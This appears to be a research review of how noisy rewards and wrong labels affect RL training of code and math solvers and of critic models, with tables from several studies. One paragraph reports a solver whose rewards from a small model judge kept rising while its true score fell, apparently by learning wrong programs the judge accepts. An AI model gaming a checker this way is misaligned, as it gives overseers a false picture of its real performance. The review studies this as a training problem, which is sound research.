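Two other solver studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report that moderate noise did little harm in their main experiments. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude that training can't yet compensate for wrong reference answers.

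Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they gave each group of attempts a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers without a code block, and is averaged over two late points in training.

| Groups with reversed results | Expected signal factor | Final score |
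|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Reversing the rewards in a fraction p of groups multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2p, because a reversal turns each attempt's advantage over the group into an equally large disadvantage. With p = 20%, 80% of groups push the model in the right direction and 20% push it in the wrong one, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. The penalty for missing code stayed correct throughout, so the rewards still carried some information even at p = 50%.

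Plesner and colleagues revised the paper to say that these results don't establish a safe level of noise. At 20% noise, the average loss was 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. In a smaller experiment on science questions, results with clean rewards and with 30% noise were also almost the same, but each setting was run only once.

The structure of the noise also seems to matter. The best score without noise was 0.900. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when all results in a group were reversed together and 0.893 when one test's results were reversed for the whole group. It fell further when the noise affected attempts separately (0.864) or individual test results (0.854). Separate errors can change which attempts look best within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting.

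Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers the model itself had produced. Earlier researchers had used the same answers and reported that even completely wrong ones caused little loss. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some correct answers were in a form the checker didn't recognise. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers, compared answers using a symbolic checker and GPT-5, and corrected the instructions through manual review. This removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers and left 12,769 problems.

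With these cleaned-up wrong answers, Zhu and Kang found no safe threshold for the share of wrong references. Average accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Training on the fully wrong data worked about as well as rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. When both had several attempts, the model trained on it also solved fewer problems than the original model.

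### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference between Plesner and colleagues' errors and Zhu and Kang's is whether an error stays the same each time a problem is used. Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to reverse a problem's results each time it came up, and by the end of the comparison each problem had come up about 33 times. If 20% of the results are reversed independently, the chance that a given problem's results are wrong most of those 33 times is less than one in 10,000. At 40%, the chance is about 12%, which fits the sharp drop in the score. Real labels are more like Zhu and Kang's, because a wrong reference answer stays wrong every time.

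The type of error also differs. Zhu and Kang's wrong references were answers the model already tended to give, so it could easily earn rewards for its own mistakes. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with completely wrong references than with correct ones. Random wrong numbers, which it could rarely match, did more damage and left the model worse than before training.

The noise rates aren't directly comparable either. When a reference answer is wrong, right answers earn nothing, but neither do most wrong answers, because they don't match it. If half of the references are wrong and such matches are rare, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is therefore multiplied by about 0.5. Reversing half of the results reduces the gap to zero. This explains why the experiment that had seemed tolerant of noise collapsed at 50%, while Zhu and Kang's model still came within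 a few percentage points of clean training on MATH-500.

At low noise rates, the findings hardly conflict. Plesner and colleagues' interval at 10% noise extends to a loss of 3.0 points, so it includes Zhu and Kang's 1.5%. The main disagreement is over whether the small losses found with changing, random errors also apply to fixed errors that follow a pattern.

Plesner and colleagues trained a solver using the verdicts of a model judge that read the code, instead of real test results. The solver's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge recognised more than 90% of the correct results but accepted more wrong ones than the larger one. During training, the rewards from the smaller judge kept rising while the solver's true score fell. This is consistent with the solver learning to produce wrong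 programs that the judge accepts, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause because the two judges differed in several ways and each was used in only one run.

Zhu and Kang also tested human errors, on a task where models translate questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

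Critic training has the less favourable feature of each experiment. The critic has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong label always rewards the incorrect one, and the signal weakens quickly. The label also stays wrong each time the critic sees the example. The solver results therefore don't justify treating 20% noise as harmless for a critic.

### What experiments with critics show

Few published experiments seem to train the same critic on the same examples and change only the share of wrong labels. The closest comparisons usually change the source of the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, for example, compared sampled, judged and human labels, which differ in their error rates and kinds of mistakes. LeanPRM improved its critic even though many of the steps labelled incorrect were sound. Without a version trained on corrected labels, it is unclear how much the wrong labels harmed the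 critic.

The table shows which kind of model each study trained and whether it controlled the noise:

| Study | Trained model | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Solver | Set by the researchers, random |
| Plesner and colleagues | Solver | Set by the researchers, mostly random |
| Zhu and Kang | Solver | Set by the researchers, fixed for each question; also human errors |
| *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* | Critic | Natural, from sampled continuations |

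An older experiment is closer to critic training, although its models classified programs rather than criticising them. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. In some runs, they replaced some of the labels with another problem chosen at random. In others, they replaced some of the labels with a neighbouring problem on the list, always using the same neighbour for a given problem.

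CodeBERT, a pre-trained model with 125 million parameters, was 98.1% accurate when trained with correct labels. With half of the labels random, it still reached 96.1%, because each wrong problem received only a tiny share of the false labels. This result is weak evidence about a critic with two verdicts, because flipping half of its training labels at random would remove the signal completely.

The neighbour errors are more relevant, because they concentrate on one wrong answer. CodeBERT lost 0.6 percentage points when 10% of labels had these errors, 2.0 at 20%, 6.8 at 30% and 12.5 at 40%. However, the task had clear, well-separated categories. A subtle bug may change only one character, so a critic probably has less evidence to outweigh a wrong label.

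To test critics' tolerance directly, a developer could start with bugs and clean programs whose labels are reliable. They could then replace 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the bugs with confirmed equivalent mutants, keep the "faulty" labels and train a critic on each version. Repeating this with equivalent mutants from a single type of edit would show how much it matters whether the mislabelled examples are concentrated in one type. The developer would need to measure false alarms, missed bugs and wrong explanations separately.

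### Selecting noisy labels for multimodal critics

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* gives the most useful recent evidence about noise in critic training, although its researchers didn't set the noise rate. They trained critics to score steps in solutions to problems that include images. The dataset contained 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, and a step was labelled "correct" if at least one of 16 continuations sampled from it succeeded.

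Only 3.6% of the steps had a "wrong" label. A clean dataset with so few errors may teach a critic little about recognising them, but the solutions with more errors also tended to have less reliable labels. The researchers therefore scored each solution on both:

score = (p × (1 − p) + 0.05) × R

Here p is the share of steps labelled correct, and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. If seven of ten steps are labelled correct and 80% of their continuations succeed, the score is 0.21. If only 20% succeed, the score falls to 0.05. A solution with ten reliable correct steps and no wrong ones also scores at most 0.05.

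Both parts are necessary because label noise alone can make a solution look mixed. If all of a solution's steps are correct but 10% of the labels flip at random, p × (1 − p) will be about 0.09 instead of 0. Choosing the most mixed solutions would therefore favour some of the worst-labelled ones, much as choosing hard-to-find bugs favours harmless edits.

The researchers trained InternVL2.5-8B on different subsets and tested it on steps that people had labelled. The last column is its overall F1 score.

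| Training solutions | Share of the data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 65.1 |
| Random | 25% | 63.4 |
| Most reliable "correct" labels | 25% | 62.8 |
| Lowest success rates | 25% | 64.2 |
| Preference for solutions with both labels | 25% | 64.7 |
| Highest combined score | 25% | 65.5 |
| Highest combined score | 10% | 65.5 |

Training on the solutions with the most reliable labels gave a worse result than training on a random selection, while training on those with the lowest success rates gave a better one. The low-success group contained many doubtful "correct" labels, but 12.6% of its steps were labelled as errors, compared with 3.6% in the random group. The benefit of seeing more errors apparently outweighed the additional noise. Selecting for both reliable labels and errors gave the best result, although the differences are small.

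The second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needed more of the data to get a similar result. It scored 64.6 when trained on the best-rated 10%, slightly below the 65.6 it reached with all the data, and it matched the full-data score with 25%. Selection therefore saved much of the training time but didn't produce a clearly better critic.

Stricter labels didn't help either. InternVL's score fell from 65.1 to 63.0 when the researchers counted a step as correct only if more than two of the 16 continuations succeeded. The stricter rule probably mislabelled some hard but valid steps as errors. Training on the success rate itself, as a soft label, gave 61.5. But SCAN improved its critic with soft labels near the estimated error, so how and where a developer softens the labels seems to matter.

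### Filtering or keeping doubtful examples

Filtering is worthwhile if it removes enough false labels to make up for the good examples it discards. For random flips, multiplying the number of examples by the square of the signal factor gives roughly the number of correctly labelled examples that would be equally informative.

The table shows it applied to 1,000 corrupted programs and 1,000 supposedly clean ones, 5% of which contain unrecorded errors. Each filter removes half of the ineffective corruptions, but the stricter one removes more real bugs.

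| Ineffective at first | Real bugs removed | Examples left | Factor | Equivalent clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No filter | 2,000 | 0.85 | 1,450 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,860 | 0.89 | 1,480 |
| 10% | 30% | 1,680 | 0.88 | 1,290 |
| 50% | No filter | 2,000 | 0.56 | 640 |
| 50% | 10% | 1,700 | 0.69 | 810 |

Filtering clearly helps when many corruptions are ineffective, but when few are, the milder filter barely improves the dataset and the stricter one makes it worse. The calculation understates the benefit of filtering when wrong labels cluster, because removing a cluster can prevent a mistake that more data would not correct. It also ignores which real bugs the filter removes. If they are all subtle, the critic can be left with no practice at finding subtle bugs.

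*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that write code. Overly rigid checks discarded valuable solutions, but without checks, poor solutions dominated the data. These models learn to imitate solutions, while critics also need faulty work to train on, so the results don't show how strict checks on critic training data should be.

For critics that write out their reasoning, better filtering can help more than a larger dataset. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of a mathematical solution and explain its verdicts. They kept an explanation only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and compared this rule with one that checked only the final verdict. The stricter rule left about 65,000 explanations and the looser one 128,000, but training on the smaller set produced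 the better critic.

In their main experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained a critic on 1,000 explanations, covering about 8,000 step labels. It scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a critic trained on about 712,000 labels without explanations. Clean data can't explain the whole difference, because the first critic also reasoned at length before giving its verdicts, while the second gave scores directly. The step-by-step filter also didn't check whether the reasons were valid, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty explanations may remain.

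A trained model can also help find wrong labels. Wang and colleagues' simplest method trains a model on the noisy data, removes every example whose label differs from the model's prediction, and trains a new model on the rest. With 40% neighbour errors, this raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 91.8%. TracIn instead looks for cases where training on an example has an unusually strong effect on the model's prediction for that same example, which can happen when the model has to memorise a wrong label. It raised accuracy to 97.1%, but the researchers gave it the true noise rate.

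Wang and colleagues found that these methods worked much less well on natural errors, which they tested using Devign, a collection of C code labelled for security vulnerabilities. An earlier manual check had found that 20% of 70 "vulnerable" examples were mislabelled. Natural mistakes often affect examples that are hard to judge, so a model may repeat the mistake or misclassify a correctly labelled example. Removing every example where the model's prediction differs from the label would also remove many of the subtle bugs a critic hasn't learned to find.

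### Reweighting, relabelling and collecting more data

Reweighting keeps doubtful examples but reduces their influence. A developer could give full weight to a bug that a test exposes and less weight to one that only a model judge has confirmed. This retains more variety than filtering, but the critic still trains on any false labels among the doubtful examples. Reweighting helps only if the weights reflect how reliable the labels are.

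*FreePRM* (2025) describes a way to reduce the influence of labels during training without identifying the wrong ones. For each step, the critic divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option called a buffer. When a training label is doubtful, the critic can put some probability on the buffer instead of fitting the label completely. This reduces the influence of noisy labels, but it can also weaken correct labels on difficult steps. The critic can still learn a labelling mistake that appears thousands of times, because the labels' small effects add up.

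Another approach adjusts the rewards using estimates of a and b. Zhu and Kang gave one such method the true noise rates, which developers would normally have to estimate. It still didn't consistently improve results when half of the reference answers were wrong, and neither did methods that limit the size of updates or skip groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. An adjustment based on average rates doesn't identify which questions have wrong answers, and the same problem arises when false bug labels come from particular types of edit.

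Relabelling can recover more than filtering because it keeps the example. Once somebody has confirmed that an injected edit left the program sound, relabelling the program as correct gives the critic an example of an edit that looks suspicious but changes nothing, which should help prevent false alarms. When a program contains an unrecorded error, adding it to the record means the critic is rewarded for finding it instead of penalized.

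Relabelling an example requires stronger evidence than discarding it does. A passing test suite, for example, isn't enough to change a label from "faulty" to "clean". For Zhu and Kang's database queries, one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Xie and colleagues had the critic relabel its own data, which is much faster but can preserve the critic's mistakes. A developer can limit the manual work by first checking the types of edit that produce the most disagreements, since finding one problem there may let them correct many records.

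Collecting more data helps most when the labelling errors are random. In the first example, 38% more examples would roughly make up for a factor of 0.85. The benefit also depends on the model. In the multimodal experiment, using all the data instead of a random 5% raised InternVL's score by 1.8 points and Qwen's by 12.0. When the labelling errors follow a pattern, the source of the new examples matters more than their number. Changing the inserting model, the set of edits or the oracle may produce different mistakes, whereas rerunning the same pipeline will mostly repeat the old ones.
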